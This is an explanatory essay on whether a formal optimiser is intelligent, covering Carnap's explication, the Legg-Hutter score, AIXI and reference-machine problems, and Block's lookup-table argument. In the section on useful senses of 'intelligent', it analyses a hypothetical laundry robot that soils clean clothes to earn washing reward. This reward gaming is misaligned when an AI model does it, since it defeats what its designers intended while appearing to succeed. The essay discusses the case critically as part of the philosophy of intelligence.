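# Whether a purely formal optimiser counts as intelligent, and which human-like traits intelligence requires

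## What is a formal optimiser, and what would calling it intelligent mean?

A formal optimiser is a system that picks whatever action scores best on a given objective and does nothing else. The idea comes from decision theory and computer science, where it is a standard model of a rational agent. People disagree about whether such a system should be called intelligent. Some think intelligence is just the ability to get the best available result across enough different tasks. Others think it also requires things that an objective and a calculation leave out, such as an eye for analogies or a sense of beauty. The dispute is sharpest for a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks, because critics can't object that it performs badly.

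Three parts describe a formal optimiser completely. The objective is the quantity the system makes as large as possible, and it attaches a number to every outcome. The world model gives the probability of each outcome under each available action. The choice rule selects the action with the highest expected score. If U stands for the objective, P for the model, a for an action and o for an outcome, the system takes the action a that maximises

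Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An action with an 80% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 20% chance of nothing has an expected value of 8, so it ranks above an action with a certain outcome worth 7. The formula does not specify where the objective came from or whether it is worth pursuing.

A thermostat barely fits the definition because it has a target temperature and a switching rule but no model to predict what the heating will do. A chess engine fits well. Its objective is to win, its model is the rules of the game, and its choice rule is a search through possible continuations. A hypothetical superintelligent optimiser would have the same three parts but apply them to the whole world instead of a chessboard.

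Almost anything looks like an optimiser from outside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, whose behaviour people predict well by supposing that it "finds" the room too cold. The success of these predictions is no evidence that the thermostat has an inner life. If maximising some objective were enough to make something an optimiser, even a brick would be one, because every object maximises the objective that awards 1 for doing exactly what that object does and 0 for anything else.

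*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by counting a system as an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't qualify because its designer did the searching. The three-part definition should likewise require that the objective, the model and the choice rule operate within the system and produce its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume a link between internal search and the coherent pursuit of a goal. Search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

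### Products of optimisation that may not optimise

Language models show why the distinction matters. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its score on an objective such as predicting the next word. The training algorithm is an optimiser, but the network it produces could be any mechanism that scores well. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected plants for reproductive success without giving them the ability to search. A plant relies on inherited heuristics, shortcut rules that usually give a good answer with little computation. Evolution also produced humans, who do plan, and training could likewise produce a network that does its own search.

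*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model before reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) as a dynamical system, not an optimiser. Its text traces a path through a vast space of internal states, and such systems don't generally move towards a goal unless they are trained to. To see how well this training works, the researchers gave reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, the same questions many times. They split the errors into bias (going wrong the same way each time) and variance (scatter between attempts). The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. The researchers also trained networks of several sizes to imitate an optimiser minimising a simple bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for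 sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

The scatter in those models' behaviour is evidence against the view that they are clean optimisers, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. A system that really did search would also show scatter if its machinery were noisy.

Evidence from inside a model partly points the other way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model moving through a grid towards a goal square. The study found a coarse map in the model's internal activity, with approximate cues to its own position and the goal's, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. This looks like a rough world model and something like an objective, but it does not show that the model also has a rule for comparing plans by their score. Today's language models therefore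 fit the definition in part, and more closely after training by reward than before it.

### Four traits in dispute, and one separate question

A formal optimiser might lack four traits. Analogy is recognising that two situations share a structure and using one to draw conclusions about the other. Aesthetic sensitivity is responsiveness to beauty, elegance and form. Human-style rationality is reasoning as people do, using rough shortcuts and weighing reasons where a formal optimiser would calculate exactly. Unconscious thought is processing that shapes a judgement or choice without the thinker's awareness.

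Consciousness is not on the list, despite the name of the last trait. In the sense that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Intelligence concerns what a system can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes the point that capacities such as finding one's way or keeping track of what others believe could in principle exist without any experience behind them. (Whether a system that gives the right answers *understands* them is a third matter, the subject of John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment.)

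*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats intelligence and consciousness as independent in principle. Its illustrative calculations show how much assessing one differs from assessing the other. The probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theory of consciousness got the most weight and how the assessor read the evidence. These figures measure only sensitivity to assumptions, but disagreement about how well the models perform could not produce such a wide range. However, the features that many theories associate with consciousness overlap heavily with those that general intelligence seems to need, so the two may well occur together. That would be a correlation, and it would not settle whether a formal optimiser counts as intelligent.

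### What makes a sense of "intelligent" useful

Arguments about what intelligence really is tend to go nowhere, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap explained why in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He described a task he called explication, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, means replacing an inexact everyday concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum). Because the everyday concept is vague, no replacement can be simply correct, only more or less satisfactory for a purpose.

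Carnap's example was "fish". In older usage, the word covered almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *Piscis*, that excludes sea mammals. They did so even though it contradicted ordinary speech about whales, because they could make far more true generalisations about *Piscis* than about sea animals in general.

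He proposed four criteria for judging a replacement. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies them to six definitions of intelligence, some of which fail.

- Similarity: the new concept should be usable in most cases where people used the old one. Defining intelligence as the time needed to run 100 metres is exact and simple, and hopeless.
- Exactness: the rules for using the concept should be precise. Chen rejects "making the best use of one's memory", because "memory" means one thing in a computer and another in a person.
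- Fruitfulness: the concept should support many general statements. For Chen this means that researchers can test for it at reasonable cost, and that a system which does better on the test also tends to do better outside it.
- Simplicity: this matters least, and mainly serves to decide between concepts that do equally well on the rest.

All four are matters of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses, and several replacements for one concept can coexist for different purposes. In the phrase "intelligent in a useful sense", a sense is useful if it keeps most of the clear cases and supports reliable general statements about what systems can do. Leaving out a trait that people ordinarily associate with intelligence is not in itself an objection, just as excluding the whales was not. It becomes one if the omission also excludes too many clear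 cases or makes the concept less useful for prediction.

Chen considers reward maximisation, the definition closest to a formal optimiser, very simple but too far from the ordinary concept of intelligence. Chen's example is a laundry robot that earns reward for washing dirty clothes and so deliberately soils clean ones. Chen takes it as clear that this is not what anyone means by intelligence. That is less clear than Chen suggests, because people call an embezzler clever without approving of the embezzling, and the robot has found an effective way to get what its designers rewarded. The example shows that the robot has a bad objective, but whether it also shows a lack of intelligence depends on whether intelligence includes judging one's goals, which is part of the dispute.

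What does the ordinary concept contain, at least among specialists? Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers to mark the criteria relevant to their use of the word. Generalisation came first with 86%, followed by adaptability and reasoning with 83% each. Only 55% chose goal achievement, which is the one thing a formal optimiser does by definition. Analogy, beauty and unconscious thought were not among the ten defined options, so the survey is no guide to how many researchers would insist on them. (Only 29% called the language models of the time intelligent, but they answered between November 2024 and January 2025, and the systems have changed a great deal since.)

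In 1963 the philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a vague concept with an exact one, as Carnap proposed, is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from vague wording and rightly disappear with it. That reply is inadequate for intelligence, because a person who doubts that a mere optimiser is intelligent may have something specific in mind. Carnap's treatment of probability offers a better answer. He concluded that the word covered two distinct concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that each needed its own replacement. "Intelligence" may also cover two concepts. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) distinguishes the view that a system is intelligent because it achieves many goals from the view that it is intelligent because of a hidden property that lets it achieve them. A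 formal optimiser could count as intelligent on the first view while it remains an open question whether it does on the second.

### Intelligence as a verdict on behaviour

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, rejects an assumption common to both, that intelligence belongs to the system. To call something intelligent, Klotz argues, is to judge how it handles a particular situation. Klotz describes this judgement as "thick", a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, since calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. If "intelligent" works the same way, the question of whether a formal optimiser is intelligent has no answer until someone specifies a situation and a standard of good performance in it.

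An agent's performance does depend on context. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that it often drops steeply outside the context to which the agent has adapted, and a chess engine away from a chessboard is an extreme case. But a runner's speed also depends on the ground, and some runners are still faster than others. Dependence on context means that a measure of intelligence has to specify the range of situations it covers. The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure based on average reward, does this by averaging over all computable environments. Klotz still has a point, because choosing that range and deciding what counts as doing well both involve values, and no formula removes them.

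The stronger claim, that no capacity underlies the verdicts, fits poorly with the rest of Klotz's paper. Its main argument is that general intelligence has not yet been shown to help a species survive, since horseshoe crabs have lasted some 450 million years without it and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000. This comparison requires Klotz to treat general intelligence as a flexibility that humans have and horseshoe crabs lack, one that carries over from one kind of problem to almost any other, and that is very close to treating it as a property of the system.

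### Three senses of "requires"

"Intelligence requires analogy" can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement over formal optimisers comes from sliding between them.

A trait is *required by definition* if a system without it would not count as intelligent, however well it performed. It is *required in practice* if a system with limited time, memory and data could not perform well across many tasks without it. It is a *human habit* if people rely on it but another intelligence could do without it. For a navigator, the ability to find the way to places is required by definition. Some record of where it has been is required in practice on long journeys with little time to spare, and steering by church towers is a human habit.

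Different evidence bears on each claim. One imagined case can refute a claim about definition, provided people would still call the imagined system intelligent. It cannot refute a claim about practice if the system has unlimited resources, so AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, cannot show that real machines need no analogies. A machine with ordinary computing resources that did well across many tasks without analogies would show this, and would also support the view that analogy is a human habit. A claim about practice can also stop being true, since a shortcut that is indispensable with limited computing resources may be pointless with more.

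The distinction also changes what it means for an optimiser to "lack" a trait. If analogy is required in practice, an optimiser with limited resources must use it to perform well, even if nobody wrote it into the objective, and one that lacks it will be weak.

Bakshi (2026) draws a similar distinction in *What General Intelligence Requires*. Humans are the only general intelligence available for study, so any list of requirements risks merely describing people. Bakshi therefore keeps a candidate requirement only if its absence would stop a system from acquiring and using skills across some substantial class of domains. The test is a good one, but it classifies every trait as either necessary or merely human. Because Bakshi's definition of general intelligence also grants the system "sufficient time and information", it misses traits that matter only when time and information run short. The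 definition excludes optimisers confined to a single domain, such as the chess engine, but not an optimiser whose objective and model cover every domain.

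## Is intelligence just success at many goals?

The main argument for calling such an all-round optimiser intelligent starts from ordinary definitions of human intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions and looked for what they had in common. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of good sense and "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in getting what one wants out of life in one's social and cultural setting. Others stressed learning from experience or solving new problems.

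Ten of these definitions have a similar structure. An individual deals with an external environment and can do better or worse there, so it must have some goal. The emphasis on learning and adapting also implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter summarise this by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range ...".

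They picked those ten for their similar views, so the agreement is partly a product of the selection. Definitions that look different are a better test of the summary. One statement, signed by 52 experts, describes intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent lacking any of these abilities would succeed in fewer environments, so their summary already covers them. They regard intelligence as the effect of whatever such abilities an agent has, including some that humans may lack.

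In their view, creativity, emotion and consciousness also matter only as far as they affect an agent's performance. They expect that creativity, suitably defined, does affect it. The formal view therefore requires no human trait by definition, though many may be required in practice, and evidence about performance could settle which. Researchers in the survey by Højer and colleagues chose generalisation and adaptability far more often than goal achievement, but those two traits are close to what "a wide range of environments" means.

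### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter turned their summary into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. It makes no difference what produces the actions, so π could be a program or a person at a keyboard.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any history. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Because the environment determines what earns reward, describing an environment also describes a task.
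- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The reference machine is the universal computer on which program lengths are measured.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
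- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests also depend on it. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average with these weights.

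Averaging over environments also separates intelligence from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note, and a player who answers no loses it. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time, unaware that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in round thirteen. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. That player does better in this environment, but players who learn from experience do better across environments in general, and one environment has little effect on the score.

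The formula ranks simple agents in a believable order. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. An agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation does better, since most environments have some regularity to exploit. Remembering two steps instead of one improves the score, as does planning ahead. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the foot for ever, except when it occasionally climbs at random.

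Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ranks below the simple table. This is reasonable for a measure of general ability. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

### How AIXI predicts and chooses

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it compactly as the best policy in a weighted mixture of environments. In practice this means repeating a cycle:

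1. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one the starting weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation and reward, it uses Bayes's rule to raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted them well and lower the weight of the others.
3. It considers every course of action open to it and every way the environment might respond, and works out the expected total reward of each course under the weighted hypotheses.
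4. It takes the first action of the best course, sees what happens and goes back to step 2.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, A with a complexity of 2 bits and B with 3, and that AIXI may press one button once. If A is true, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. If B is true, the left gives 0 and the right gives 0.5. The starting weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so A is twice as likely as B, and the expected reward is about 0.67 for the left button and 0.17 for the right. Before AIXI presses either button, a light comes on, which had a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.8 under B. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.025 for A and 0.1 for B, so B is now four times as likely as A. The expected reward is now 0.2 for the left button and 0.4 for the right, so AIXI presses the right.

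No computer can run the real AIXI, because it has infinitely many hypotheses and no program can calculate K for every object. It is still a formal optimiser in the full sense, with total reward as its objective, the weighted mixture as its world model, and the search through courses of action as its choice rule. The objective does not have to be reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of objectives that score the whole history of actions and observations. The main difficulty is that some hypotheses stop making predictions partway through a history. The designer can interpret this as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance of what comes next, and how the agent values its options depends on that interpretation.

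An agent can do extremely well without this design. Kim and Lee describe an agent called AIQI that never models its environment. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices. They proved that AIQI can eventually come as close to the best possible performance as its designer likes, provided its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. AIXI cannot meet that standard in all computable environments, according to an earlier theorem. Broad success therefore doesn't require an explicit model of the world, so being intelligent on the formal view is different from being a formal optimiser.

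### The score depends on the reference machine

A program that is short on one computer may be long on another, so K(μ) depends on the choice of reference machine. A toy version of the score with three environments shows why this matters. A specialist earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the other two, and a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Environment | Complexity on machine 1 | Complexity on machine 2 | Specialist earns | Generalist earns |
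|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits (weight 1/4) | 3 bits (weight 1/8) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 bits (weight 1/8) | 2 bits (weight 1/4) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Third | 5 bits (weight 1/32) | 5 bits (weight 1/32) | 0 | 0.6 |

On machine 1, the specialist scores 0.25 and the generalist scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244, so the specialist narrowly wins. On machine 2, the first two complexities swap. The specialist's score falls to 0.125 and the generalist's stays at 0.244, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent behaves differently.

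Swaps like this can be made between machines that resemble ordinary programming languages. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) compares reference machines similar to Lisp and Prolog. Environments that lists can describe compactly have short programs on the Lisp-like machine and therefore count for more, while the Prolog-like machine gives more weight to environments with a structure of logical rules.

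Legg and Hutter knew about the problem but expected its effect to be minor for highly capable agents, as long as the machines were simple. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translating program, so changing the machine alters K by at most the length of the translator. But a translator of only ten bits allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can matter, a result that undermines Hutter's own measure. Their main example, the dogmatic prior, takes any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always doing nothing, and adds a hypothetical environment that enforces it. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to "hell", where reward is zero for ever, as soon as it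 deviates. On a suitably chosen reference machine, the environment has a very short program and so a huge starting weight. If it has about 99% of the weight, disobeying has an expected value of at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AIXI will obey as long as it expects to get more than that by obeying.

Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because while AIXI obeys, the hell hypothesis makes the same predictions as the normal ones. AIXI could test the hypothesis only by disobeying, but the hypothesis gives it a strong reason not to. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit. AIXI can get stuck on a policy that gets only every third digit right, and so receive less reward than an agent that guesses at random.

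Pure prediction does not have this weakness. A forecaster sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent, by contrast, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

One corollary, titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", is that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on another. An unchanged AIXI can also score badly if the measure puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to the minimum reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, is almost the most intelligent agent possible on some reference machine.

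Another argument for AIXI's superiority did not seem to depend on weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent is. Whenever two agents would act differently, some computable environment rewards the first agent's choice for ever and gives the second nothing, so neither can do at least as well as the other in every environment. Pareto optimality therefore does not show that AIXI is superior, since even an agent that does nothing has it.

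These results refute the idea that mathematics alone supplies one correct scale of intelligence. They do not refute the informal definition, since an agent that does nothing does not achieve goals in a wide range of environments in the ordinary sense of the phrase. They also show that optimising is not enough for intelligence, even on the formal view. The dogmatic AIXI chooses perfectly given its beliefs but achieves very little, because its model of the world is bad and it never corrects it.

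### Can the bad machines be excluded?

One objection is that the rigged machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural and offer their results as a guide to what a natural machine must avoid. However, nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he was looking for does not exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer by proposing that any class of machines well suited to prediction must not be free to weight hypotheses arbitrarily.

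Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. But choosing the standard machine raises the same problem again, and the test may still admit some rigged machines. By Leike and Hutter's calculations, if AIXI obeys its dogma whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, imitating the ordinary machine on the rigged one takes at most ten extra bits. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends largely on the length of the program that describes the dogma, which is very short for a dogma like "do nothing".

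People might instead agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests this for prediction, with the common machine serving as a "Schelling point", an option people can converge on because they expect others to choose it too. A convention would make Legg-Hutter scores comparable, as the metre does for lengths. But unlike switching from metres to feet, switching reference machines can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent.

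Legg and Veness built a practical test on one very simple machine, using a programming language with only eight symbols. They generated random programs, treated each as an environment and averaged the agent's rewards. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so the test favours simple environments without anyone having to calculate K. They argued that very powerful agents would do well whatever the machine, provided they could practise on sample environments first. The choice of machine matters for more limited agents, though they expected the test to still be useful. A simple machine emphasises small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. A more complex one could include space and elementary physics, and so weight problems by how often they come up in the real world, but it would be much harder to build.

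That last idea shifts the focus from "all computable environments" to the tasks people care about. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a result between 0 and 1. Anyone can calculate this score without a reference machine, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights.

This weakens the formal view less than it might appear to. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formal definition. Favouring simple environments makes sense for an agent that knows nothing about where it is, but less sense for people who already know a good deal about the world in which they will use the agent. They have reasons unrelated to program length for caring more about medicine than about tiny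 abstract puzzles.

### AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence

Legg and Hutter still use the score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote on what might come after human-level AI, describes a continuum of machine intelligence. An artificial general intelligence performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by the report's standard, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the upper end of the continuum, which real systems can approach but never reach.

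The approach is possible in principle because some algorithms get steadily closer to AIXI as they get more computing power. The brute-force versions are impractical because even a steady rise in intelligence would require very rapidly growing amounts of computation. Genewein and colleagues also caution against comparing AIXI with a finished language model. AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is between AIXI and the whole procedure that trains a model, or between the trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same data. A more specialised method could outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI eventually overtakes it as the range of tasks widens towards all computable ones.

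They are less worried about the choice of reference machine than Leike and Hutter are. They acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice, although theorists often consider it irrelevant in the limit. They also acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems that have to be useful in this one, and suggest restricting the score to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so they also consider a softer version that keeps every task but changes the weights.

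AIXI has been described as solving the problem of exploration automatically, because it tries unfamiliar actions whenever the information should increase its later reward. This is compatible with the dogmatic prior only because AIXI uses its own starting weights to calculate whether exploring will increase that reward. If those weights are bad enough, it calculates that exploring never will.

Genewein and colleagues say they use the score for orientation, not as a literal measurement. With ideal algorithms it would rise smoothly as computing power grew, but the abilities of actual systems may be "jagged", far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Two agents with similar scores below the maximum can also be good at largely different things. In the toy example, the specialist and the generalist score 0.25 and 0.244 on machine 1, and these scores don't show that one of them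 fails completely in two of the three environments.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think that this unevenness undermines the idea of a scale. They accept most of the formal view. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But they deny that this capacity can be reduced to a single number in any non-arbitrary way.

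They argue that nobody has a definitive list of possible goals and environments, let alone the correct weight for each. If a system's intelligence is 3.56 under Model X, it will be very different under some Model Y that is about as plausible. Using humans as the standard doesn't help, because humans also succeed only in a narrow range of conditions. They are helpless in the deep sea or the middle of the sky, and they can't sense electrical fields in water as some animals do. On this view, defining general intelligence as doing well at the tasks humans favour is a prejudice in favour of one species. Leike and Hutter's theorems are a mathematical counterpart to this argument, showing that even the most principled weighting available contains an arbitrary choice.

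Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant" systems, which greatly exceed humans in some respects and fall well short in others. Schneider's examples include chatbots, which have a much wider range of abilities than a chess engine but don't have the abilities of a normal adult. Such a system may never go through a stage where it resembles a human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think as people do. A system can be familiar in its behaviour, its internal workings, or both.

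If intelligence is success at many goals, a single success or failure cannot settle whether a system is intelligent. Researchers can make an image classifier completely mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to see. Critics have taken such mistakes to show that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, an above-average IQ score does not show that a language model can cope with the range of situations an average person can.

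A single number summarises human intelligence better than this argument might suggest. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that *g* reflects one underlying ability, but the correlation alone is enough to make a summary score informative. That correlation need not hold for machines. Legg and Hutter themselves pointed out that a computer could get a respectable IQ with a collection of separate programs for the usual types of question, and be nearly useless at anything else. Whether one number summarises AI systems well is therefore an empirical question, which depends on how closely their abilities are correlated.

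Some systems can also be compared without any scale. If one system does better than another at every task on a list, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. This never happens over all computable environments, which is why Pareto optimality turned out to be trivial, but it can happen over a list of tasks that people care about. Restricting the tasks loses the proofs about AIXI, but it allows some rankings that hold under any weighting. A superintelligence comes close to this case, because humans could rank above it only if the weighting were concentrated on the few tasks where they kept up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is much stronger when each system does better than the other at some tasks.

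### How uneven are current systems?

The systems of late 2026 are of that mixed kind. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results in mathematics that very few people could have produced. They include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They also include candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly any computer must solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, in October 2026, that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof.

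AI systems do less well at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reported in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%. So the best of these systems still fell short on most of the projects, which professionals complete routinely. The proofs came from several systems, so this comparison doesn't describe any one model's abilities, but it does show that the state of the art can differ widely between two kinds of intellectual work.

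A deliberately crude calculation shows how the choice of weights can change a ranking. Suppose a measure of intelligence has two tasks, settling a famous conjecture and completing freelance projects. An AI system scores 1 on the first and 0.413 on the second, while a competent freelancer scores 0 and 1. The AI ranks as more intelligent if the conjecture has more than about 37% of the weight, and the freelancer does if it has less. No fact about either determines the right weight, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right on this point.

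However, the break-even point changes as agents improve. When the Remote Labor Index appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%. With that score and the same result in mathematics, the AI would have come out ahead only if mathematics had more than 49% of the weight. If an agent matched professionals on every project, it would come out ahead at any weighting that gave mathematics some weight.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. This forecast does not follow from their point about scales, because a system can work in strange ways and still be better at everything on a given list. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is some evidence against the forecast for work done at a computer, but it is not evidence about manual dexterity and everyday vision, their examples of where AI struggles.

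## Can a lookup table or brute-force search be intelligent?

The Legg-Hutter score measures only what an agent achieves, so a system could in principle score highly without doing anything that looks like thinking. A lookup table stores the right response to every possible situation in advance. Brute-force search tries every option when a situation arises and keeps the best. If either could match people at everything and still not be intelligent, then intelligence would depend on how a system gets its results as well as on success at many goals.

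### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Block was arguing against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. That idea grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart.

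Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's lines all make sense. They might write that party's lines as his Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores the conversations. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. It never gives a foolish reply, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers.

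Ned Block compares the lookup-table machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but an onlooker can't judge from them how clever Jones is.

Block claims that some ways of producing behaviour rule intelligence out, but he does not require a mind to work like a human one. He would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved as people do, even if psychologists found that their minds worked quite differently. He thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is too elementary, not because it copies, since it would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced it. Block admits that he can't say how rich the processing must be, but suggests that richness may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving.

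AIXI does well by that standard. It learns from every observation, applies one general method to any problem, and works out answers that nobody thought of beforehand. Trying every option is a process of learning and problem solving, even if it is also an elementary one, and Block's machine does neither. His argument therefore counts against tables, not formal optimisers. A table isn't a formal optimiser anyway, because it contains no objective, world model or rule for comparing actions.

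### Does it matter that the table could not exist?

Block roughly estimates the table's size by assuming that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. He points out that a branching tree with one stored reply to each remark would avoid much duplication. If the judge types half of the sentences, the tree still has 10^750 branches, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

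The same calculation for a language model gives an even larger number. Such models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1000, or about 10^4699, possible prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long. The table needs a row for each prompt, and each token added to the prompt length multiplies the number of rows by 50,000.

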